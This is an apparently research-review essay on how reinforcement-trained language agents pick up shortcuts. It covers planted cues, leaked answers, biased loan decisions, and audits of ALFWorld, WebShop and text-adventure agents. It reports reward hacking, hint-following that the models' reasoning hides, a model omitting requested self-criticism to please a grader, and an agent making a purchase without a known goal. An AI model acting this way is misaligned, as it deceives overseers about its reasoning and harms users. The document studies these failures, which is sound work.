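In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues planted cues in the training questions of an agent that could search the web or run Python code before answering. They trained the agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 hard maths problems, which usually call for code. In each run, they added one cue to every question of one kind and left the other kind unchanged.

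Three of the cues suggested searching: a tag that looked like an entry in a web index, a tag with the word "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. Three others suggested code: the header of a notebook cell, the first line of a Python script, and a tag with the word "code". None of them indicated whether a particular question needed a tool.

Their definition of a tool shortcut has two conditions. For a question x, a cue a and a tool T, the agent has the shortcut if

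π(T | x, a) is much greater than π(T | x), and

P(correct | x, T) ≤ P(correct | x, some other choice).

The first condition means that the cue makes the agent more likely to use the tool. The second means that using the tool doesn't help, though it needn't do any harm either, since an agent can search, ignore what it finds and still answer correctly.

To measure the first condition, Yang and colleagues gave the agent each test question with and without the cue, then subtracted the rate of tool use without the cue from the rate with it. After training with the answer-tag instruction, for example, the agent searched on 23.4% of the hard maths problems with the instruction and 1.7% without it, a rise of 21.7 points. The table shows the rise for all three search cues. Its last two columns come from runs that penalised needless tool calls.

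| Cue attached to factual questions | Hard maths | School maths | Hard maths, with penalty | School maths, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | +19.9 | +39.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Answer-tag instruction | +21.7 | +9.5 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Reference tag | +7.7 | +20.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

The cues had little effect on the untrained model (changes of −0.2 to +0.4 points) or on copies trained on the same questions without them (−0.3 to +1.8 points). Training with the cue therefore created the bias, which the model did not already have.

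The web-index tag's effect would have been hard to detect from accuracy alone. The tag raised the share of school maths problems on which the agent searched from 0.9% to 40.1%, but lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%. The answer-tag instruction reduced accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

The code cues had no comparable effect. After Yang and colleagues trained models with these cues attached to the maths problems, adding the cue to factual questions changed needless Python calls by between −0.3 and +5.2 points. Copies trained without the cue changed by up to 5.3 points on the same kind of test, so there is no sign of a learned shortcut.

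Yang and colleagues think the difference comes from what the agent learned. During the 30 training steps, its accuracy on factual validation questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while its accuracy on the hard maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%. It learned to use search but made little progress with Python, so it had no newly learned use of Python to associate with the code cues.

Another possible explanation is that the code cues were simply worse cues. Yang and colleagues checked this by swapping them. When they attached search cues to the maths problems, needless Python calls again rose very little. When they attached code cues to the factual questions, where the agent does learn to search, needless searches on maths rose by at most 3.5 points. So a well-learned tool wasn't enough to produce a large rise in needless calls, and the cue also had to suggest that tool.

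This reading is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The experiment compares one tool that the agent learned to use with one that it didn't, and the two differ in many other ways. It lacks the obvious test of showing a code cue to an agent that has learned to use Python. The answer-tag instruction is also hard to explain this way, because it has no obvious connection with searching yet had the largest effect on hard maths. Yang and colleagues suggest that the format is common in systems that answer questions by searching, which may be right, but an explanation like this is easy to find after the fact. They also ran each condition only once, so differences of a few points mean little.

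The threshold mentioned earlier calls for the same caution. With the answer-tag instruction, needless searches on hard maths rose by 11.7 points when 80% of the examples with the cue were paired with search, and by zero at 70%. At 50%, where the cue is uninformative, they rose by 2.1 points. The simple gradient model has no sharp threshold, because the push towards a cue weakens gradually as the cue becomes less reliable. Thirty steps may be too few for a weaker push to have a visible effect.

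### What the penalty depends on

The remedy was to subtract 0.5 from the agent's reward for each needless tool call. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, was given the question, the tool and the agent's input, and classified the call as needless if it judged that a competent model could have answered correctly without the tool. A correct answer earned 1, so a correct answer with two needless searches earned 0, the same as a wrong answer with none.

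The needless searches almost disappeared, and accuracy on the maths tests did not suffer. It is less clear how the penalty achieved this. The cue appeared only on factual questions during training, so the judge never had a chance to penalise the mistake being tested, which is searching on a maths problem that contains the cue. The agent may have learned to search only when it needs to. Or it may have learned to search less in general, since the judge could also penalise searches for facts that a competent model would know. Yang and colleagues report the results with the penalty for maths, where the right number of searches is zero. Search rates on factual questions would help to tell the two explanations apart.

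The penalty also depends on the judge correctly identifying needless calls. This is easy when an agent runs a web search for an algebra problem, but much harder when an agent looking for a mug opens one more cabinet, which may or may not be a waste of time. A developer also has to know which decisions to have judged, and to pay for a judgement on every call.

It wouldn't have helped with the always-A questions, because a judge checking the choices one by one would have approved every A.

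### Hints that give the answer away

Models learn very quickly to use a leaked answer, which, unlike an option's position, depends on the particular question. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, put the correct answer in front of each maths problem, disguised as the problem's ID number. As with the always-A questions, the reward was confounded, since copying the number and solving the problem both gave the right answer. Qwen2.5-3B learned to copy the number and failed when the researchers removed it or replaced it with a wrong one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, got the same result with GRPO. The reward rose sharply during training, but the model then did badly without the hint.

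Wang and colleagues put the leak in only about a quarter of the data, all from one source of olympiad problems, and the model still learned to use it where it appeared. They also made the hint harder to read, for example by writing "3x3+3" in place of 12. With the plain answer, Qwen2.5-7B got close to full reward within a few steps. Each extra step of arithmetic in the hint slowed learning, but the model ended up near full reward every time. Making the cue harder to extract therefore delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it, at least when the real problem was harder still.

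Another group of experiments tests whether a model's written reasoning mentions a planted hint that the model is following. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic established this design in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to the summary in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), they found that models can learn to exploit hints systematically during reinforcement learning yet seldom mention them. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues use a similar set-up and give detailed figures.

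Turpin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B with GRPO on MMLU questions. In 90% of the questions, a hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the model was rewarded for choosing it. The hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, a black square next to an option, and a line of leaked metadata containing the answer. The reward was faulty rather than confounded, because it directly favoured following the hint. The experiment therefore can't show that a correct reward produces shortcuts, but it does show how well the model's written reasoning reveals one.

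Training raised the share of answers swayed by the hints from about 10% to more than 99%, but the model rarely acknowledged their influence. It did so in 8% of the affected answers before training and 11% afterwards, so after training 88% of all its answers followed a hint that the model did not acknowledge. Hints left out of the training also became more effective and swayed 69% of answers, much as the habit of answering A spread to MMLU.

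Turpin and colleagues also tried to remove the bias before reinforcement learning by training the model to reason about hinted questions as if the hint weren't there. This cut the hints' influence from 10% to 2.5%. After reinforcement learning, the influence rose to 99%, and the model acknowledged the hints only 1% of the time. Removing a bias before reinforcement learning therefore doesn't stop it from returning if the reward favours it. Teaching the model in advance to mention hints worked better. It then followed them just as often, but acknowledged them 94% of the time.

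Admission rates can also be high. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on MMLU questions, half of which included hints to wrong answers. Of 15 sampled answers that followed the hint, an automatic judge counted 13 that said so, and two human readers counted 12 and 11. But this model tends to mention the hint even before training, whether or not it follows it. In another task, the model learned to leave out self-criticism that the user had asked for, because criticism made the grader more likely to find fault, and none of 15 sampled answers revealed this strategy. The admissions in the first task therefore seem to have come from the model's existing habit of mentioning hints, not from a general tendency to disclose what it had learned.

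### Two routes from the cue to the choice

In the juice-box response, the reasoning reaches 2 but the answer is 3, so the error is visible. Other shortcuts leave no such contradiction. In *Do models say what they learn?*, which they describe as preliminary, Arditi, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to decide on loan applications, rewarding it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The model soon followed nationality in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases, but never gave it as a reason.

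The model gave other reasons, which changed with the nationality. One applicant, a 65-year-old administrator, spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. When the application described him as Canadian, the model called the deficit a minor concern and recommended the loan. When only his nationality was changed to American, the model called the deficit a sign of financial strain and turned him down.

Arditi and colleagues then kept the written reasoning fixed, changed only the nationality in the application, and had the model decide again. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same, so nationality had mostly influenced the decisions through the reasoning. In the always-A models, by contrast, the letter largely influenced the answer without going through the reasoning.

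The training data may account for some of the difference. Each maths question had a right answer that the model could work out, and it kept doing so in its reasoning. In the loan task, the label depended only on nationality, so the model had no independently correct decision to reach by reasoning. The training schedule for the maths models, which began with answer letters alone, may also have encouraged them to choose an answer directly.

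Someone monitoring a text-acting agent needs a different check for each of the two cases. If the agent writes that it should walk to the cabinet but then picks the first option on the list, comparing its reasoning with its action will catch the mistake. If the order of the list affects which option the agent finds reasons for, its reasoning and action will agree, and the problem will show up only in a counterfactual pair, where the agent sees the same situation with the list in a different order.

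### Whether competence protects

Mishra and colleagues found that the larger Qwen models mostly resisted a shortcut, which suggests that competence makes shortcuts less likely. Yang and colleagues' result suggests the opposite, because they found a shortcut only around the tool that the agent had learned to use well.

Much of the conflict arises because the studies use "competence" differently. In the maths study it means being able to solve the questions when training begins, which leaves little to gain from the letter A, while in the tool study it means improving during training. The agent in the tool study improved on a task it had started badly: the untrained model answered only about a quarter of the factual test questions correctly, and learning to search roughly doubled that. The reward therefore had a lot of new behaviour to reinforce, and the cue was present every time.

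Both results fit the explanation that a shortcut forms when the model starts with much room to improve and training succeeds in changing its behaviour. On the hard maths problems, the agent also had much room to improve, but training changed its behaviour little and no shortcut formed.

Resistance to a planted cue seems to depend on the combination of model, task and cue, not on the model alone. Qwen2.5-7B mostly resisted the always-A questions in one study, but copied leaked answers within a few steps in another, by Wang and colleagues. They had kept only hard problems, to give the model a reason to look for a way around them, and their cue gave the answer itself.

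Llama 3.1-8B remains a problem for the account, since it did well after shuffled training and still collapsed. The letter-only first stage may explain this. A model that solves word problems by writing out the steps isn't necessarily good at them when it has to answer with one letter, so its competence at that stage may have been low. An easy test would be to measure each model's letter-only accuracy before training and compare it with how far the model later collapsed.

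Being good at a task also doesn't protect an agent from learning a shortcut that doesn't reduce its reward. The agent in the tool study solved about 90% of the school maths problems before any training, but after training the web-index tag still led it to search on 40% of them. Skill at maths protects an agent's answers to maths questions, but not the other choices it makes along the way, unless the reward depends on those too.

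A model that can answer questions correctly can still learn to follow a misleading cue if the reward favors it. Llama 3.1-8B answered 73% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly before Turpin and colleagues trained it. After training, it followed the hints almost every time, and its accuracy on questions without hints dropped to about 65%.

### From planted cues to ordinary training

These experiments show that training with a reward that is correct on every example can still lead a model to follow an incidental cue, even if the model showed no such tendency before. Mishra and colleagues demonstrated this for the letter or position of an option, Wang and colleagues for a number in the prompt, and Yang and colleagues for a tag that affects an intermediate action.

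The researchers designed these experiments to make models learn to cheat. This is a sensible way to get models to study, but the results don't show how often a model would miss the cue in ordinary training. The cues were perfectly or almost perfectly reliable, and Wang and colleagues filtered out easy problems. Both they and Zhang and colleagues trained each model until its reward exceeded that of a model trained without the cue, and only then counted it as having learned to cheat.

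Models don't always learn planted exploits. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that getting models to use these exploits through reinforcement learning was harder than EleutherAI's researchers had expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used don't readily transfer the habit from one coding problem to another. When they instead trained models on examples of exploits, the GPT-OSS family generalised the habit much more readily. An option's position is probably among the easier cues to learn, because choosing the first option takes one step, while exploiting a coding problem usually takes several correct steps.

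Most of these models are also small, with half a billion to 14 billion parameters, and the training runs were short. The tool-using agent, for example, trained for 30 steps. A longer run on more varied data would include more exceptions to any one cue, but it would also contain more cues and give the model more time to learn them. None of the experiments trained an agent through long episodes with a new list of actions at every step, as is usual in text games.

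Some of this also happens in ordinary training, without a planted cue. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) treats having few possible answers, as in multiple-choice and true/false questions, as a loophole, because a model can earn reward by guessing while it writes plausible reasoning. Wang and colleagues noticed that models they trained on such questions grew less reliant on their written reasoning, and they also suspect guessing. A random guess is right a quarter of the time with four options and less than 3% of the time with the three dozen actions of the ALFWorld step. But if the list follows a regular order, as ALFWorld's does, an agent can learn to guess much better than chance.

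It is hard to tell from the training data whether agents rely on a misleading cue. The researchers in these experiments knew which cue to remove because they had planted it. With an agent from an ordinary training run, someone has to guess which parts of the prompt matter, change them one at a time, and see whether the agent's choices change.

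## Audits of trained agents: scrambling, hiding or editing the text

The simplest way to audit a trained agent is to hide part of its prompt. If the agent does just as well with the room descriptions blanked out, it doesn't need them. A collapse in its score is harder to interpret, because the agent may have needed the missing text or may just have been thrown off by a kind of prompt it had never seen.

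### Text adventures without readable text

The earliest of these experiments, done before large language models became standard, used small networks that learned each game from scratch. Yao and colleagues trained the DRRN, the network that scores each action separately, on twelve human-written text adventures from the Jericho collection. They also trained two versions of it on altered text.

One version of the agent received only the name of its current location, such as "Living Room", instead of the full description. The other received no language. A hash function turned each observation and action into a number, which was used to produce a fixed random vector. The same text always gave the same vector, but two texts that differed by one word gave unrelated vectors. The agent could therefore recognise a text it had met before but had no access to its meaning.

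| Final score | Full text | Location only | Hashed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 290 | 86.3 | 290 |
| Deephome | 57 | 8.5 | 58 |
| Pentari | 26.5 | 21.7 | 51.9 |
| Zork I | 39.4 | 29 | 35.5 |
| Average share of the maximum, all twelve games | 21% | 12% | 25% |

Hashing lowered the final score in only one of the twelve games, Zork I. The agents played the same game repeatedly with the same random seed, so they only needed to remember which action had worked in each situation. When Yao and colleagues let the random events vary between episodes, the full-text and hashed agents both averaged about 17% of the maximum score.

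The location-only agent finished with lower scores than the full-text agent, but its best episodes were nearly as good (35% of the maximum on average, against 38%). It could do this even though "Living Room" looks the same whatever has happened in the room, because the set of valid actions changes with the state of the game.

In Zork I, for example, a rug in the living room covers a trap door. Suppose the agent has learned to rank "open trap" above "move rug" whenever it is in that room. The game doesn't offer "open trap" until the agent moves the rug, so the agent does that first and then opens the trap door. Its ranking and the observation stay the same throughout, but it makes the right moves in the right order because the game leaves out options that don't apply yet.

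These results show that an agent can earn the reward in these games without understanding the text. But each altered agent had trained on altered text from the start, so the results don't show that the ordinary DRRN ignored meaning. To find out what an agent relies on, researchers have to change the text after training.

### Rewording the actions

In 2015, He et al. trained a DRRN on a game called Machine of Death, then tested it on a version in which two people had reworded almost all the actions. The descriptions of each situation stayed the same. The average score fell slightly, from 11.2 to 10.5.

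The agent also gave similar values to the old and new wordings. In a scene where a crowd flees in terror, it valued "Look up" at 16.6 and "Turn up and look" at 17.5. It valued "Ignore the alarm of others and continue moving forward" at −21.5 and "Disregard the caution of others and keep pushing ahead" at −11.9.

He and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned to understand language to a useful degree. But the agent represented each text only by the words that occurred in it, and the rewordings kept some of those words, such as "look" in the first pair and "others" in the second, so it could have done quite well by recognising them. Weaker networks in the same study also scored about the same after the rewording, with one going from 5.2 to 5.1 and another from 3.4 to 3.6, so even an agent that plays badly can keep its score when the text is reworded.

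Zelinka (2018), in *Using reinforcement learning to learn how to play text-based games*, tested a different network that read words in sequence on the same reworded game, and couldn't consistently reproduce the DRRN's result. Copies of this agent that scored almost identically on the original wording scored very differently on the new wording. Some beat the DRRN's result and others did much worse. Results averaged over the course of training showed some success in only one of the game's three storylines.

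This doesn't refute the original finding, because Zelinka's network was different, but it makes a result from a single trained agent hard to trust. An episode of Machine of Death involves few decisions, and one bad choice can ruin it, so a copy can do well by luck. Even an agent that chose at random finished with a positive score in about 8% of 10,000 episodes.

### What game rewards do to word meanings

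A pretrained language model already encodes that "axe" and "hatchet" have similar meanings, which ought to help an agent handle reworded text. Gruppi, Dan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this information survives training on a game in *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used two small language models, ALBERT and RoBERTa, to turn the game's text into vectors for a separate network that chose the action. In some agents they froze the language model, and in others they updated it using the game's rewards.

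They also included a hashed-text agent, whose memorising stopped working when the words were new. In a set of house-tidying games, it earned 0.58 of the maximum score with words familiar from training but only 0.15 with new ones. The agent with a frozen ALBERT earned 0.66 and 0.65 respectively.

Agents whose language models were fine-tuned on the game rewards learned less well than those with frozen language models, even on the training games. When Gruppi and colleagues paraphrased the observations or swapped in synonyms, the fine-tuned agents' scores fell, while the frozen agents' scores held up. The hashed agent scored no points on the reworded Zork I.

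After fine-tuning on Zork I, RoBERTa's vector for "bloody axe" had moved towards "kitchen", because the two appear in the same rewarded stretch of the game. "Egg" and "nest" had moved away from "chicken", a word the game never uses. These shifts show incidental associations inside the model, though the evidence is a two-dimensional plot of a few words, and such plots distort distances. The set-up also had a weakness that current agents don't, because a separate network had to learn from vectors that kept shifting. The damage may be smaller when the language model itself chooses the action, as it now usually does.

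### A script that solves ALFWorld

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, audited language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning on ALFWorld's household tasks. They first wrote a simple script called Patrol to test how much reading the benchmark requires.

Patrol counts how often each kind of object appears in each kind of place in the training games, then searches the most likely places first. At each stop it checks only whether the object is there. Once it finds the object, it follows a fixed routine for that type of task. When told to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet, for example, it checks cabinets 6 and 5, finds the bowl in cabinet 4, takes it, cleans it and puts it away in a total of ten steps.

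The Patrol script solves all 134 games in ALFWorld's "unseen" test set, in an average of 9.7 steps. The benchmark's hand-coded expert solves 90.3% of them, even though it can track the game's hidden state. Patrol fails on two of the 140 "seen" games. In one of these, the ladle it needs is on a dining table that it would search only after 27 cabinets.

The one fact the script takes from the description is also available from the admissible-action list, which includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" exactly when there is a bowl in cabinet 4 for the agent to take. A version of Patrol that reads only the list also solves all 134 unseen games.

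Chen and Chen then added decoys, so that the list included an option to take the target object at every place, whether or not the object was there. The success rate of the version that reads the list fell to 18.7%, while that of the version that reads the description stayed at 100%. Both versions score 100% under normal conditions, so an agent's success rate under those conditions can't show which version it resembles.

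### Emptying the descriptions and adding decoys

The audit covered six models. Two were the standard 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, with no training on ALFWorld. The other four were trained on it with PPO (an older policy-gradient method), GRPO, or GiGPO (Feng and colleagues' method, which also compares actions taken from the same state). All six received the ALFWorld prompt described earlier, the format used in training.

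In the "blind" test, Chen and Chen emptied every observation in the prompt but kept the true list. In the "decoy" test, they kept the observations and added the false "take" actions. The table gives the percentage of unseen games that each model solved.

| Model | Normal | Blind | Decoy | Blind and decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, no game training | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.5B with PPO | 50.7 | 25.4 | 42.5 | 9.7 |
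| 1.5B with GRPO | 60.5 | 18.7 | 49.3 | 6.7 |
| 1.5B with GiGPO | 79.1 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no game training | 18.7 | 9.7 | 19.4 | 8.2 |
| 7B with GiGPO | 91.8 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 23.9 |

The 7B model with GiGPO, which Chen and Chen call GiGPO-7B, normally solves 123 of the 134 games. It still solves 100 when every observation is empty and 112 when the list contains decoys, so either the observations or a list without decoys is enough for most games. With both changes it solves only 32, doing about as well as the list-reading script did with decoys.

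The smaller GRPO agent depended far more on the descriptions and kept less than a third of its success without them. Showing an agent the action list during training therefore doesn't automatically teach it to play without the descriptions.

With the list removed altogether, no agent solved any games. GiGPO-7B, for instance, wrote "coffee table 1" where the game accepts only "coffeetable 1". The list supplies both the spelling of the commands and information about the room, so this test can't separate the effect of losing one from the effect of losing the other.

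Using the list to find the bowl isn't necessarily a fault, because the interface provides the list and in ordinary ALFWorld it is always correct. The agent would fail only if someone deployed it with a list that was missing or wrong. The blind score shows that success in ALFWorld is poor evidence of understanding the descriptions, but it doesn't show that the agent has acquired a bias.

### Measuring the response to a single edit

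Success over a whole episode doesn't show what drove any one choice. For that, Chen and Chen took 1,376 situations from games that the expert had solved and edited each one so that the correct next action changed. They might add the target object to an empty shelf, remove it from a shelf where the expert had picked it up, make a closed cabinet appear open and empty, or replace the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens." They define the responsiveness to an edit *e* as

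R = σ · [π(A | edited prompt) − π(A | original prompt)],

where A is the action whose correctness the edit changes and π is the probability that the agent chooses it. The sign σ is +1 if the edit should make the action more likely and −1 if it should make it less likely. Chen and Chen estimated the probabilities from eight answers to each prompt.

If an agent never tries to take a bowl from an empty shelf, but tries in four of eight answers after an edit adds one, its responsiveness is 0.5. If it tries to take a visible bowl in all eight answers, and still tries in two of eight after an edit removes the bowl, the change is −0.75 and the responsiveness is 0.75. An agent that ignores the edit scores 0.

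Chen and Chen made each edit in the description alone, in the list alone, or in both. The averages over the four kinds of edit were:

| Model | Description only | List only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, no game training | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 1.5B with GiGPO | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no game training | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 7B with GiGPO | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

After training, the smaller model responded more to the list and the larger one more to the description. The smaller model had responded almost equally to both before training, so its stronger response to the list mostly arose during training. The larger model had already responded more to the description, and training roughly doubled its response to both.

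Reward training didn't make these agents less responsive to the state of the game. Part of the increase in responsiveness may just reflect that the original models were bad at choosing sensible actions of any kind, but the results still don't fit the idea that an agent trained by reward learns to ignore the text.

Editing only one source also makes the prompt inconsistent. If the description mentions a bowl but the list has no "take bowl", an agent may well notice the bowl and still avoid a command the game apparently won't accept. The figures for the description alone may therefore understate how much the agents read it.

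### Object order made no measurable difference

Chen and Chen also made edits that shouldn't matter, adding an unrelated object or reordering the objects in the description. They measured the effect with total variation, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one set of choices into the other. For GiGPO-7B, the total variation was 0.21. But the agent samples its answers, so two sets of answers to the same prompt also differ, and the total variation between those was 0.20.

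With eight answers per prompt, 0.20 amounts to between one and two different answers. The irrelevant edits changed the agent's choices about as much as repeating the same prompt did. This is a negative result for position bias, but a limited one, because that much sampling noise could hide a small preference and the figure covers unrelated objects as well as reordering.

Chen and Chen reordered the objects in the description but left the action list in alphabetical order, so their audit cannot show whether GiGPO-7B favours actions near the top or the bottom of the list.

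Showing that an agent reads the list does not show that it follows the list's order. One agent might choose "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" because the line mentions a bowl, and would choose it anywhere in the list, while another might choose it because it is the last line. In an alphabetical list, "take" commands tend to come near the end, so the two agents could often make the same choice. Shuffling the list would distinguish them, but the results would again have to be compared with repeated answers to an unchanged prompt.

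### Failed actions and false hints

In another test, each attempt to take, clean, heat, cool or place an object had a 30% chance of doing nothing. The description-reading script never checked whether its actions had worked, so its score fell to 33.6%. Adding a rule to repeat any action that returned "Nothing happens." restored the score to 100%, with fewer than two extra steps per game.

GiGPO-7B still solved 87.3% of the games, but it repeated the failed action straight away in only 13 of 403 cases. Usually it carried on as if the action had worked, found that the next step wasn't possible, and then went back, which added 7.4 steps per game. In the single-edit tests, its responsiveness to a report of failure was 0.03, even when the action list also showed that nothing had changed. The GRPO agent did better, at 0.30, and every other model scored below 0.1.

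A likely reason is that valid actions always work in ordinary ALFWorld, so agents gained nothing during training by checking this information. A developer could easily miss the problem, since the success rate dropped by less than five points.

The last test added a hint to the task about where to find the object. A true hint raised GiGPO-7B's success to 99.3%, and a false one lowered it to 64.9%. The agent went to the hinted place first in every unseen game.

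Following the hint was reasonable, as an agent has no reason to expect false information in its instructions. But a wasted trip should use only a few of the 50 steps. The 27-point drop suggests that the agent often failed to resume its search properly, although the success rate doesn't show when those games went wrong.

### Text that is unread or merely unfamiliar

None of the agents had encountered empty descriptions, decoys or failing actions during training. Chen and Chen point out that an agent might fail these tests for that reason alone, and they suggest fine-tuning a control agent on the altered games. If a little practice restored its performance, the original failure would look more like a lack of exposure than an inability to use the text.

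This makes some of their results more informative than others. GiGPO-7B solved 74.6% of the games with strange, empty observations, so it can clearly play most of them without descriptions. The fall to 23.9% with both changes is harder to interpret, because the agent lost its information and also faced a prompt that was unfamiliar in two ways.

The audit also provides little evidence about training methods. Chen and Chen tested one trained copy of each agent, once per game. With 134 games, the sampling error on a success rate is up to about four percentage points, and another training run with the same method could produce an agent that behaves differently, as happened with Zelinka's copies. The 7B agent and the 1.5B agents came from different developers, so size may not explain why the 7B agent responds more to descriptions.

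Comparing a trained agent with its starting model helps only if the starting model can play. Qwen2.5-7B solved 18.7% of the games normally and 9.7% blind, scores too low to show much about what it relied on. The single-edit tests work better here because the model doesn't have to finish a game.

### New names for the same actions

Renaming the actions is a milder change, because the prompt still contains everything the agent needs. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the actions in 16 environments, using synonyms in one version, such as "press" for "click", and meaningless symbols in the other. The actions kept the same effects, and the prompt described each of them.

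Unlike agents trained by reward, these agents learned by imitation, through supervised training on recordings of a stronger model. In the online shop WebShop, one imitation-trained agent from the AgentLM family fell from 61.2 points to 4.4 when names were replaced with synonyms and to 3.1 when they were replaced with symbols. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, rose from 46 to 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with symbols, so the new names weren't hard in themselves. In a similar test, a trained agent kept writing "click" even after an environment message listed only "find" and "press" as valid.

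Gu and colleagues tested some models both before and after training, which makes the cause clearer. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B in two environments.

| Qwen3-8B | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, before training | 46 | 47 | 52 |
| ALFWorld, after training | 51 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| WebShop, before training | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| WebShop, after training | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |

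In ALFWorld, imitation training raised the score by five points with the old names but lowered it by more than ten with the new ones. The usual score alone would show only a modest improvement. In WebShop, the same kind of training produced a large gain, nearly all of which remained when the wording changed. Imitation can evidently teach either a skill or a set of phrases, depending on the environment.

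Gu and colleagues also offered both names for each action at once and counted which one the agent used. Their measure, interface reliance, is

IR = exp[ average over tasks of log((n_old + 1) / (n_new + 1)) ],

where n_old and n_new are the numbers of times the agent used the old and new names. An agent that used the old name seven times and the new one once would get (7 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 4 on that task. If it used each name once on a second task, it would get 1 there, and its overall score would be 2, the geometric mean.

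Because models may be biased toward whichever name comes first, every test was run in both orders and the counts were averaged. Averaging balances out this bias but also hides how strong it was. In ALFWorld, two AgentLM agents scored 15.5 and 9.9, compared with about 1 for two models without the training.

In WebShop, the AgentLM agents scored close to 1, even though renaming had hurt performance the most there. An agent can score 1 either by using both names equally or by using neither, so the score needs to be interpreted together with the renaming test.

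Reinforcement learning could create a similar habit, because an agent's successful attempts always use the interface's own names for the actions. Training on one prompt format also wouldn't reward the agent for learning others. But Gu and colleagues didn't train with rewards, so their results show only that the problem can arise when an agent learns from fixed examples.

### Reasoning that would fit any situation

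Most current agents write out some reasoning before they act, and this reasoning can also stop reflecting the situation. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) tracked agents' reasoning during reinforcement learning on tasks such as box-pushing puzzles, navigation and mathematics. The reasoning often drifted towards stock phrases that would suit almost any input, a pattern they call template collapse.

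Developers commonly monitor the entropy of an agent's text, a measure of how varied it is, but entropy can miss the problem. If X is the input and Z is the reasoning, then

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

The total variety of the reasoning, H(Z), is the sum of two parts. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning reveals about which input produced it, and H(Z | X) is the variety that remains when the input stays the same.

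Suppose an agent faces two situations (X) equally often, one with a bowl in view and one without, and writes some text (Z) in each. If it writes "let me be systematic" half the time and "I should think carefully" the other half, whatever the situation, H(Z | X) is one bit and the mutual information between X and Z is zero. If it always writes "there is the bowl" when the bowl is in view and "no bowl here" when it isn't, H(Z | X) is zero and the mutual information is one bit. A developer who tracked only H(Z | X) would think the first behavior was better.

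*RAGEN-2* estimates the mutual information with a matching test. For each piece of reasoning, the model computes the probability that it would write that text in response to each prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the input, the prompt that produced it should usually give the highest probability. With 64 prompts, reasoning unrelated to the input would be matched correctly 1.6% of the time.

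During ordinary training, matching accuracy fell before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, one version of the matching measure had a correlation of 0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. A correlation of 0.39 is useful for an early warning but far too weak to predict a given agent's success.

The proposed cause starts with the weak reward gradients described earlier, which arise when an agent's attempts at a prompt earn similar rewards. On such prompts, the KL penalty and the term that keeps the output varied are as strong as ever, and they act in much the same way whatever the prompt contains. Wang, Gui and colleagues sorted prompts by how much the rewards varied and found that the reward gradients were smaller where rewards varied less, while the gradients from the other two terms stayed about the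 same size.

They then trained only on the prompts with the most variation in reward. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on the box-pushing puzzle, this raised the best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9%. It also helped in most of their other experiments, though a GRPO agent got three points worse at navigation.

Their measure covers only the reasoning, not the action. An agent could score poorly by writing a stock phrase and still pick the right action from the list. It could also score well by repeating the task, since such reasoning is easy to match to its prompt, and then do something else.

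### Removing or replacing the task

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a case of this second kind in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*. They trained a model on examples that restate the task before each action. In one ALFWorld game, the model correctly wrote that it had to put two cellphones in the safe, but it then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

In their first test, they replaced the task with "xxxx" partway through a game and left the rest of the prompt alone. They told the models that they could ask a question instead of acting, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 94.6% in WebShop and 36.7% in ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments.

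Whether GPT-5.6-Sol acted or asked about the task depended heavily on what it had just done. In ALFWorld situations with an obvious next step, such as when it had picked up an object and walked to a cabinet, it acted 99.7% of the time. When it still had to choose an object or a destination, it acted only 28.9% of the time and otherwise asked about the task.

Acting without a task isn't always a mistake. Opening a cabinet does no harm whatever the goal is, but buying something can. In one WebShop case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the user's goal was unknown, inferred that there must have been some reason for selecting grey curtains a moment earlier, and bought them.

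That test used existing general-purpose models, so it didn't measure the effect of training on these games. To measure that, Liu and colleagues replaced the task with one that made the expert's next action wrong. If the expert had chosen blue on a product page, the new task might ask for red. They replayed the games to check that the agent could still complete the new task, then counted how often it took the old action anyway.

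They ran this test on Qwen3-4B before and after training with GRPO. For comparison, the table includes the same model after supervised training on recorded games.

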